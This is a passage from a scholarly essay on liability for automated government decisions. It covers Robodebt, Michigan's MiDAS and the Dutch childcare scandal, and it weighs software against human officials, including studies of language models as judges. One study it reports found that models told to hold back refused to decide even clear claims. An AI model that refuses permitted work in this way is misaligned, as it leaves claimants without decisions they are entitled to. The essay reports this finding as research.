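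The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The lawyers used them to allege misfeasance by five senior officials. In June 2026 Justice Beach approved a new settlement, with another A$475 million in compensation and up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. People can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment, which can include up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after a relative or partner died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death.

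The case settled, so no court has found that the five officials committed misfeasance. Still, the same software error became far more expensive once there was evidence about what officials knew. Beach thought holding the government liable for its officials' conduct would have been "smooth sailing". The difficult part of a trial would have been proving each official's state of mind.

The court expects the last individual payments in July 2028, 13 years after Robodebt began. The scheme was the main part of a package meant to save A$1.7 billion over five years. It has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

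#### Action against individuals

Individuals have faced far milder consequences. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission reported that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times in total. It could not impose penalties on those who had already left.

The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In March 2026 the NACC found that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, one official intentionally misled another department while it was preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC did not refer either of them for prosecution, partly because criminal courts could not use key admissions they had made during its investigation. Inquiries that can compel people to answer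 questions are good at finding out what happened, but they may leave prosecutors with little evidence they can use.

The six included Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports that the NACC made no corruption finding against him. The Royal Commission had concluded that he allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had changed. Morrison rejected its criticisms. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that all the investigations the Royal Commission recommended have now finished.

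### Michigan's false fraud findings

Like Robodebt, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) claimed money back, but it also accused people of fraud. The state's unemployment agency introduced it in October 2013. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how it worked. When MiDAS found a discrepancy between a worker's records and an employer's, it sent the worker a questionnaire. It classified anyone who didn't reply within 10 days online, or 14 by post, as having committed fraud. It did the same for anyone who ticked certain boxes, even if they said the mistake was unintentional.

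The system then added a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. Patti Jo Cahoo, who says she never saw the questionnaire, faced a demand for $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380. If people did not appeal within 30 days and did not pay, the system targeted their tax refunds for collection, and the agency could take money from their wages. Many found out too late, some because the notices had gone to online accounts they no longer used.

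Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS could not assess. But MiDAS applied "logic trees" that the agency had written, and these equated silence with fraud. Staff who decided cases themselves used the same logic trees.

The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that had also involved an investigator, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure exactly how much the investigators helped. Investigators had still been involved in about 9,900 of the wrong findings. In most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not meant to deceive anyone.

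The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Refunds did not make up for the time people had spent without the money, so Grant Bauserman and others sued for damages. The agency had demanded $19,910 from Bauserman and taken his tax refund, then concluded that he had been entitled to his benefits. The agency argued that the state constitution gave him no right to damages.

In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three that people can claim damages from the state for breaches of its constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or an adequate remedy already exists. Claimants do not have to show that the official who harmed them was following a state policy. The majority reasoned that a right nobody can enforce is not really a right. Two of the dissenters objected that only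 the legislature may create such claims.

Michigan settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 40,000 people had been wrongly accused of fraud, but only those who lost money without a chance to defend themselves could share in the settlement, and distress alone did not qualify, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023).

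Officials again faced few consequences. The state moved the agency's director to "special projects" in January 2017, the Associated Press (2017) reported. In the federal case, she and another supervisor relied on qualified immunity, an American doctrine that protects officials from paying damages unless they broke clearly established law. A federal appeals court accepted this defence in 2023. It reasoned that the four remaining claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money, and that no earlier case showed this was inadequate (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*). New technology makes this defence easier because claimants have fewer earlier cases to cite.

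### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The debts claimed in Australia and most of the fraud findings in Michigan were wrong under the existing rules, but in the Netherlands the courts upheld the rule that caused much of the harm.

The Dutch tax authority paid parents most of the cost of childcare in advance, and parents paid the rest. If parents could not prove that they had paid their whole share, the authority demanded the entire year's benefit back. A mother with a childcare bill of €10,000 might receive €9,000 and owe €1,000. If she could prove only €900 of that, she had to repay all €9,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

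Software helped determine who faced these demands. From 2013 the tax authority used a machine-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials checked those with the highest scores. For part of that time, the model took account of whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that officials were not told why an application had scored highly. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for its discriminatory use of nationality data.

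The model's bias explains why some parents were unfairly singled out, but not why their debts were so large. An unbiased model would have spread the same ruinous demands more evenly. Officials also treated many parents as fraudsters over small administrative mistakes and refused them payment plans.

The courts had upheld the demands, so parents could not argue that they were invalid, and most of the remedy came through politics. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published its report. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, held the office again after the next election. The state has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and each receives at least €30,000, so the minimum payments alone total over €1.2 billion. Prosecutors decided not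 to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

### The companies that build the systems

Contractors can be partly to blame, but it is often hard to make them pay. FAST Enterprises built MiDAS, and the consultancy CSG Government Solutions advised the agency and managed the project. Both argued that the agency made all the important decisions.

This was partly true. The agency wrote the logic trees, and CSG had recommended that an examiner review the computer's proposed decisions. But CSG also advised the agency to spread earnings evenly when it lacked better evidence, the same mistake made in Robodebt. It advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud, and it helped write a specification for software that could decide every type of issue "without staff intervention".

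In 2021, in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused to dismiss the claims against the two companies. It held that several parties can cause the same harm, and that the agency's wrongful decisions were a foreseeable result of the companies' work. FAST had pointed out that MiDAS was not a "person" whom anyone could sue. The court replied that MiDAS "did not create itself", quoting an earlier appeal ruling.

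The companies could not claim qualified immunity because they were private. FAST also argued that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith. The court rejected this defence, partly because Michigan law already required the agency to appoint "representatives" to examine claims, and software did not qualify as one. FAST's contract also counted against it because the company had promised that its templates would meet certain federal and state legal requirements. The ruling only allowed the claims to continue, and they were still pending when the appeals court ruled on the officials' immunity in 2023.

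The agency's contract with its supplier matters just as much. If the supplier of Joan's system has capped its liability at £500,000, and 2,000 carers have each overpaid £650, the agency must refund £1.3 million but can recover at most £500,000, leaving taxpayers to cover at least £800,000. The cap doesn't bind Joan, who never signed the contract, but to sue the supplier herself she would have to show that it owed her a duty of care. She may also need to see the code to prove that the supplier was careless, and trade secrecy makes that harder, as the Houston teachers found.

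The EU's new Product Liability Directive removes some of these obstacles. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. Victims must prove that a defect caused their damage, but they don't have to prove fault. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence while protecting trade secrets, and can presume that a product was defective if, for example, the company refuses.

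However, the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so a claimant like Joan could not use it to recover £200 in interest. Someone who developed a medically recognised psychological illness after being wrongly found to have committed fraud might have a claim, though she would have to show that software that miscalculates a debt is unsafe, not just wrong. The supplier could also argue that the agency's rules caused the harm. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI.

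### If no official had decided

None of the five senior officials in the Robodebt case had decided what any person owed. The lawyers accused them of designing and maintaining an unlawful scheme, which shows that people can be responsible for automated decisions they never made. If decisions were fully automated, some kinds of responsibility would still apply more readily than others.

Whether a decision is invalid and whether money must be repaid hardly depend on who made the decision. Counting back pay is unlawful whether a caseworker or a formula does it, and Joan is entitled to her £650 either way. The main exception is the *Pintarich* problem, where she may have nothing to appeal against because no human made a decision. Deeming provisions can fix that by treating the automated output as an official's decision.

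Damages become harder to win as knowledge becomes more scattered. With a written formula, a court can ask what the person who approved it knew, much as the court did in *Quoine*. But suppose the agency's learned model starts counting back pay after a routine update. The engineers tested the update properly, the head of automated decisions saw good results, and nobody noticed the problem for six months. There was no misfeasance, because nobody knew that the notices were unlawful, and no negligence, because nobody was careless. Joan gets her £650 back but bears the £200 herself, which is a practical responsibility gap whatever philosophers conclude about blame.

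When an automated system replaces caseworkers, there is no caseworker to discipline for a wrong decision, though this matters little if the caseworker would only have been following guidance. Managers who choose and monitor the system can still be disciplined, but only if someone has defined their duties. An agency without caseworkers also loses potential witnesses, so someone else has to notice when the system makes mistakes. In Michigan, the director said she had switched off automatic fraud decisions after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often.

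Political responsibility is the least predictable kind. A minister can blame a supplier or a "glitch", and voters may find that more believable than blaming thousands of civil servants. But a single faulty system can harm so many people at once that it becomes a national scandal, while the same number of mistakes by different caseworkers might never make the news.

### Strict state liability

The state could agree to pay for losses that unlawful automated decisions cause, whether or not anyone was at fault. France already comes close to this, because its courts generally treat an unlawful decision as a fault in itself, though claimants must still prove that it caused their loss.

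In 1970 Germany's highest civil court refused to compensate a driver after faulty traffic lights had shown green in two directions, because no official was to blame. A law passed in 1981 would have treated a technical device's failure as a breach of duty if the state had let the device exercise public power in place of people and the same failure by a person would have been a breach. The Constitutional Court struck the law down in 1982, but only because the federal parliament lacked the power to pass it.

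The agency chooses the software and keeps the savings, so it seems fair for the agency to bear the losses too. Joan could then recover her £200 without proving what anyone knew. The victims of Robodebt might not have had to wait for a Royal Commission to find the documents.

The effect of strict liability on agencies' incentives depends on whether it also covers decisions made by people. Suppose an agency sends 200,000 notices a year, of which 6,000 would be wrong if software decided and 12,000 if caseworkers did. Each mistake costs the recipient £200, and the caseworkers' wages come to £1.25 million. If the state were strictly liable only for software, the agency would pay £1.2 million in compensation if it automated and £1.25 million in wages if it did not. Adding the cost of the software would make automation more expensive than keeping the caseworkers, who make twice as many mistakes.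 If the state were strictly liable for every unlawful decision, the caseworkers would cost £3.65 million in wages and compensation, and the software would be much cheaper as well as more accurate.

When a government does not compensate people for its mistakes, they bear the losses themselves, and at the moment they are often people on benefits. A government might object that it cannot afford to compensate everyone for every mistake. A limit on small claims, or a fixed payment like the ones in the Robodebt settlement, would keep the administrative costs down.

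Strict liability would compensate people only for unlawful decisions, so it would not have helped the Dutch parents while the courts were upholding the demands against them. Taxpayers would fund the compensation, so the officials responsible may hardly notice. There may also be less pressure to find out what anyone knew if Joan no longer has to prove it.

The state should therefore combine it with personal duties for whoever runs the system, such as testing it before use, monitoring complaints, and suspending it when tribunals keep finding the same mistake. A manager who ignored 50 such rulings could then be disciplined without proof that she knew the system was unlawful. In Robodebt, tribunals had rejected averaging many times before the government stopped using it, and a duty to act on their decisions could have ended the scheme years earlier.

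## The case for letting software decide

If agencies had to pay compensation only for software's mistakes, they would have a reason to keep using officials who are less accurate than the software. Laws that require a human decision-maker can also lead to more wrong decisions. If a caseworker had to decide every case at the agency that sends 200,000 notices a year, 6,000 more people a year would get the wrong result.

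The case for automation, like the case against it, starts from rights. The statute entitles Joan to £75 a week, so an official who awards her £50 deprives her of a third of her allowance, even if the official made an honest and careful attempt to get it right. She also has a right to be paid on time and to receive the same amount as any other carer in her position. People therefore have a claim to correct, prompt and consistent decisions, and officials often fail to provide them. Where software does better, insisting on a human deprives some people of money, visas or care to which they have a legal right.

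### A right to demand automation

In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) turns this argument into a legal proposal. Huq would give people a right to a well-calibrated machine when a machine decides. Lobel would also let people demand AI wherever it outperforms humans, require institutions to deploy it there, and sometimes prohibit humans from intervening. Lobel finds hundreds of bills, reports and executive orders that seek to restrict AI, but almost nothing that would require it.

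Aviation rules let airliners fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. Pilots give up the controls because the margin for error is small, whereas laws on AI tend to require more human involvement as the stakes rise.

Lobel argues that critics hold AI to a double standard when they list its failures without asking how often people fail at the same task. Lobel wants them to compare the two on how well each performs, how many people it can serve, how easy it is to explain, how easy its failures are to trace, how fast it can improve, and who bears the losses when it goes wrong. Joan's formula would do better than a caseworker on most of these, though perhaps not on the last.

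The comparison with flying is limited because an agency can count miscalculations, as investigators count collisions, but has no similar count of wrong judgments about hardship. Lobel also relies on some contested evidence, including the claim that risk scores such as COMPAS reduce racial bias overall.

Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, make a more cautious case. They agree that an automated system need only do better than actual officials, who get tired, favour evidence that confirms what they already believe, and treat people differently by race. They suggest that due process might one day require governments to use algorithms, if these become fairer and more consistent than people.

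But Coglianese and Lai say an agency should meet four conditions before it automates. It needs enough money and expertise, a goal precise enough to state mathematically, plenty of relevant data, and data that match the people whose cases the system will decide. Then it should ask whether the system does the task better and how it affects the people who use it and society more widely. The decision about Joan's debt would probably pass. The hardship waiver fails the second condition unless an official first defines hardship, and a model trained on carers with steady jobs might fail the fourth because Joan works irregular shifts.

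### How officials actually decide

The best evidence of inconsistency comes from officials who decide many similar cases. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88 per cent. Differences between the applicants could hardly explain such a wide gap.

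In 2017 the US Government Accountability Office estimated that a typical claimant's chance of winning a disability benefits appeal could vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge, after allowing for other differences between cases. If two judges at those extremes each heard 500 comparable appeals, one would allow 230 more than the other. If each appeal has one right answer, at least 230 of the 1,000 results must be wrong, whichever judge is more accurate. Some disability cases could reasonably go either way, so the true number of errors may be lower. The figures are also old, and judges may have become more alike since.

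Delay also deprives people of their rights. In 2024, applicants for US disability benefits waited more than seven months on average for a first decision, and about 3.7 million cases were pending in the immigration courts by the end of that year. If Joan had to wait 30 weeks for a first award of £75 a week, she would go without £2,250. She would eventually receive the money as back payment, but that would not prevent her from falling behind on the rent while she waited.

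Software would shorten some waits more than others, because it can calculate an award in less than a second but cannot make an employer answer a letter. According to *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), American unemployment offices struggled with the surge in claims during the pandemic mainly because finding out the facts took so long.

### A language model as judge

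A system that calculates an award from a formula is easy to compare with a caseworker. Newer research tests whether language models can also apply law that needs interpreting.

In *Judge AI*, an experiment first reported in January 2025, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges. Half of the versions included a precedent that supported the conviction, and half included one that supported overturning it. The defendant was either remorseful or contemptuous of the court, which was not supposed to affect the decision.

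When the precedent supported conviction, every judge upheld the contemptuous defendant's conviction, but only 40 per cent upheld the remorseful defendant's. GPT-4o upheld the contemptuous defendant's conviction in 24 of 25 runs and the remorseful defendant's in all 25. Its decisions were much like those of a group of law students who had also taken the test. The 31 judges were split between four versions, so the exact percentages mean little, and a judge could argue that remorse was relevant to what the defendant had intended.

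*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) later tested GPT-5 and federal judges on a more ordinary case, in which a passenger suffers $750,000 worth of pain and other non-financial harm in a car crash. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law does not, so the judge must decide which state's law applies. Wyoming uses a fixed rule that applies the law of the state where the crash happened. South Dakota uses a looser standard that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment took to be the state where both parties lived. GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, while the 61 judges gave it 52 per cent of the time.

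That result probably overstates the model's advantage over the judges, who had only 50 minutes and no clerks. Posner and Saran also doubt that the looser standard has only one right answer, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been reasonable judgments. But the judges also did worse than the model under the fixed rule, which does have one right answer.

The judges seem to have disliked the cap. They applied it in 31 per cent of cases, although the law called for it in 46 per cent. To a legal realist, who thinks that judges do and perhaps should look beyond the rules, this may be a virtue. Posner has suggested that a model's perfect obedience could be a weakness. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked in a lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

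AI systems may well be the right choice for most benefit decisions. A claimant such as Joan needs someone to apply the earnings rule as Parliament wrote it, which a good law student could do. Departing from a rule can also harm the other party. A judge who ignores a damages cap out of concern for the passenger violates the driver's rights by making the driver liable for $500,000 more than the law allows. The legal realist objection, that rules alone don't determine outcomes, is more persuasive when the law requires judgment, as with the hardship waiver.

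Legal scholars disagree about what such results justify. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, argues that anyone who thinks judges should simply apply the text of the law ought to welcome machine judges. Kieffaber also imagines a model that gives people its opinion before they act, so Joan could find out what an extra shift would cost her. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, reply that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

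### Deciding without enough facts

Both of those experiments used complete files, whereas Joan's was incomplete because the payroll record did not show what the £1,300 was for. Afane and colleagues worked with Colorado's labour department to test models on unemployment claims, some of which left out a fact that the decision depended on. The right response was to ask for more information. Four leading AI platforms, given the statutes and the department's guidance, responded correctly to an average of only 15 per cent of these incomplete claims.

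Telling the models more firmly to hold back made them refuse to decide clear cases as well. A better method made the model use a checklist to find any missing facts that the law required before deciding. With this method, the model was right 89 per cent of the time across complete and incomplete claims. So the fault is at least partly fixable, but an agency would still need to know whether its own staff get more than 11 per cent of similar claims wrong.

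### Mistakes that repeat

Fairness depends partly on whether a system's mistakes fall on different people each time or on the same people repeatedly, and average accuracy doesn't measure this.

The clearest recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), for which Google researchers wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in sets of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, the same five averaged 85.8 per cent, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 per cent.

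GPT-6.2 Astra failed nearly the same questions every time. It was right 97.8 per cent of the time on one try and 97.9 per cent when only one of four tries had to be right. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from questions a model always got wrong, and the rest from answers that varied between tries.

If a benefits system behaved like this, Joan could submit the same claim four times and get the same wrong answer, while a neighbour with almost identical circumstances got the right one. Checking the result with another company's model might not help. In one set of four question variants, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, and most answered the other three correctly. A person might be a better check, because people and models tended to find different kinds of question hard.

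The test exaggerates the problem in some ways. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved misreading an image. People answered the original questions correctly 90.8 per cent of the time, less often than most of the models, and they didn't have to answer 16 times in a row. But the gap also appears in legal work. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a language model that checked contracts against an organisation's policies was right 76.1 per cent of the time on average, but right on all ten runs only 69.1 per cent of the time.

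Eligibility rules with exceptions to exceptions can produce the same pattern. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, asked Claude Opus 4.6 to decide 68 cases under an invented statute on spacecraft certification. The model got seven wrong, each time rejecting an applicant who qualified. They reran those seven cases ten times each, and the model was wrong all 70 times. Better instructions reduced the wrongful rejections from seven to four but led the model to approve 20 applicants who did not qualify.

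A month later, most of the failures had disappeared, although the model's name and version had not changed. Another unannounced change could make the results worse. Simpson and colleagues recommend having language models draft the rules from the statute, having experts check them, and having ordinary software apply them. Their company sells such a system, so they have a financial interest in the comparison, but the advice fits Joan's case well because experts could see how the drafted rules treated back pay.

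Consistency also depends on which model an agency buys. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports how often five AI systems recommended breaking a contract when a better offer came along and the other party could be fully compensated. In the basic version of the experiment, GPT-5 recommended it every time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 per cent of the time. That gap is wider than the one between the two judges in Miami. An agency that used a single model would treat everyone alike, but switching suppliers could reverse its answers.

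### Ten thousand errors or four thousand

Software can make fewer mistakes than officials overall but more in a particular group. Suppose 100,000 people claim a benefit and all of them qualify. Officials wrongly refuse 10 per cent, spread evenly across all groups. Software wrongly refuses only 4 per cent, but all 4,000 of those people belong to a group of 8,000 who work for two employers at once, so half of that group lose a benefit they are entitled to.

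The software wrongly refuses 4,000 people instead of 10,000. It wrongly refuses 9,200 fewer people outside the group but 3,200 more inside it. Somebody who did not know how many jobs she would have should prefer the software, because it cuts her risk of wrongful refusal from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. But for somebody in the group, who already has two employers, the software raises that risk from 10 per cent to 50 per cent.

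She can fairly complain that she is being harmed for everyone else's benefit. But the 9,200 could complain just as fairly if the agency kept its officials for her sake. Nobody could list them as victims, because nobody can say in advance whom the officials will refuse.

The totals still understate how much the software harms her. Suppose everyone has to renew the claim every year for ten years, and their circumstances don't change. If the officials' mistakes are random, an average claimant loses the benefit for one of those years. The software refuses the same 4,000 people every year and nobody else. Most families could recover more easily from one bad year than from ten in a row.

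Something close to this happened when Posner and Saran also tested GPT-4.1, an older model, on their car crash case. It was right every time under South Dakota's standard and wrong every time under Wyoming's rule, apparently because it always chose the law of the state where both people lived. Its overall score was 50 per cent, almost the same as the judges' 52 per cent. But the judges made mistakes in both states, whereas the model would have given everyone in Wyoming the wrong result.

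What the group has in common also matters. If the 8,000 were an ethnic minority, the software would probably be unlawful however much it helped everyone else. Officials' mistakes also fall more heavily on some groups. Claimants assigned by chance to a strict judge are one such group, and Coglianese and Lai cite research showing that sentences vary with the defendant's race.

While nobody knows about the group, software is the better choice because it wrongs fewer people and the agency has no way to protect those the software harms. Once the agency finds the group, it cannot defend relying on software alone or officials alone. It could let software decide for the other 92,000 people and send the 8,000 in the group to officials, who would wrongly refuse 800 of them. It could also correct the software, and Coglianese and Lai point out that fixing one algorithm may be easier than retraining many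 officials. How just the system is therefore depends heavily on how hard the agency looks for groups like this.

### What appeals change

Appeals change the totals little if few people use them. If one wronged person in ten appealed and every appeal succeeded, officials would leave 9,000 wrongful refusals standing and software would leave 3,600. Even if nobody appealed against the software, more than 60 per cent of the people wronged by officials would have to appeal successfully for officials to leave fewer wrongful refusals standing than the software.

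People with two insecure jobs may have less time to appeal than others. If only 2 per cent of them appeal, the software's decisions lead to 80 successful appeals, compared with 1,000 under the officials. A manager who judged both systems by successful appeals would think automation had cut mistakes by 92 per cent, when it had cut them by 60 per cent, and would be least likely to notice the group that suffers most.

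On the other hand, a single successful appeal against the software could lead the agency to all 4,000 cases if it searched for everyone else with two employers. But the agency has to be willing to search, as Robodebt showed.

### Three narrower proposals

Few people would hand over every decision to software at once. Three more limited proposals keep some of the benefits of automation and meet some of its critics' objections. The figures below show each proposal's results for the 100,000 claims, assuming that officials still get one case in ten wrong and ignore the software's conclusions.

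| Arrangement | Wrongful refusals in the group of 8,000 | Wrongful refusals among the other 92,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials decide everything | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |
| Software decides everything | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Software grants, officials decide the rest | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Software decides, and a quarter of those refused ask for a human | 3,100 | 0 | 3,100 |
| Software decides only for groups where it makes fewer mistakes | 800 | 0 | 800 |

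#### Automate grants but not refusals

Here the software approves 96,000 claims immediately and passes the other 4,000 to officials, who wrongly refuse 400. Nobody is refused a benefit unless a person has considered the case. Supporters of automation concede that accuracy on average is not enough to justify a refusal, while opponents concede that software may exercise legal power without a human, since granting a claim changes a person's rights just as refusing it does.

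The result looks so good partly because everyone in the example qualifies. In a real scheme, the software will mistakenly approve some people who do not. Taxpayers then lose the money, or the agency later asks for it back, leaving people like Joan in debt for a grant they accepted in good faith. An agency that automates grants should therefore be slow to recover money it paid out through its own mistake.

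Automation bias is another risk, because officials would see only files that the software had declined to approve and might assume something was wrong with them. If they wrongly refused half of the 4,000 instead of a tenth, 2,000 people would lose out. Everyone whose file went to an official would still have to wait for a decision, though the wait should be shorter because officials would have 4,000 files instead of 100,000.

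#### A human decision on request

Under this proposal, the software decides at once, and anyone unhappy with the result can have an official decide the case again from the beginning, without giving a reason or showing that the software made a mistake. This gives critics more than an ordinary appeal would, because even someone whose result was correct can get a human decision. Supporters of automation also have to accept that officials will introduce some mistakes.

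The critics would drop the requirement that a person be involved from the start, which also protects people who never ask for a review. If a quarter of the 4,000 people wrongly refused ask for one, officials correct 900 cases and 3,100 wrongful refusals remain. Joan would also need her allowance to continue while she waits for the review. Otherwise the right to a review would be worth least to people who cannot afford to wait.

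If Joan can reject the software's decision and ask for a person, as Lobel proposes, a Colombian who has been assigned the strictest judge in Miami could reasonably ask for software. Letting people try both and keep the better result would reduce wrongful refusals, but it would also give people who do not qualify two chances to be approved by mistake. An agency could limit that by making the second decision final, even if it was worse for the applicant.

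#### Lower error for every group

The strictest proposal allows automation only where an audit shows that the software makes fewer mistakes than officials for every group it affects. In the example, officials would still handle the 8,000 and software would handle the rest. Supporters of automation concede that a gain for most people cannot justify a greater risk for a few, and critics concede that software can decide cases without a human once it has passed the audit.

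The groups where the software does worse are hard to find. A random sample of 1,000 decisions would contain about 40 mistakes, all among roughly 80 people with two employers. An auditor would see the problem if they compared people by number of employers, but if they compared them by age, sex and region, they might see only an error rate of 4 per cent. The auditor can't solve this by testing every possible group. Among 200 groups where the software was no worse than the officials, about ten might look worse by chance at the usual statistical threshold. And if groups can be any size, every person the software wrongs belongs to a group of one with an error rate of 100 per cent.

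The law would have to specify some groups in advance, such as those that discrimination law protects and those that the benefit rules treat differently. The agency could add others in response to complaints or appeals. It would have to repeat the audit whenever the supplier changed the model, even if the version number stayed the same.

Audits often can't check decisions about hardship waivers because there is no agreed right answer, so this proposal would leave many discretionary decisions with people. The agency would also have to measure its officials as closely as its software, for example by having experienced staff decide a sample of files again without seeing the first result.
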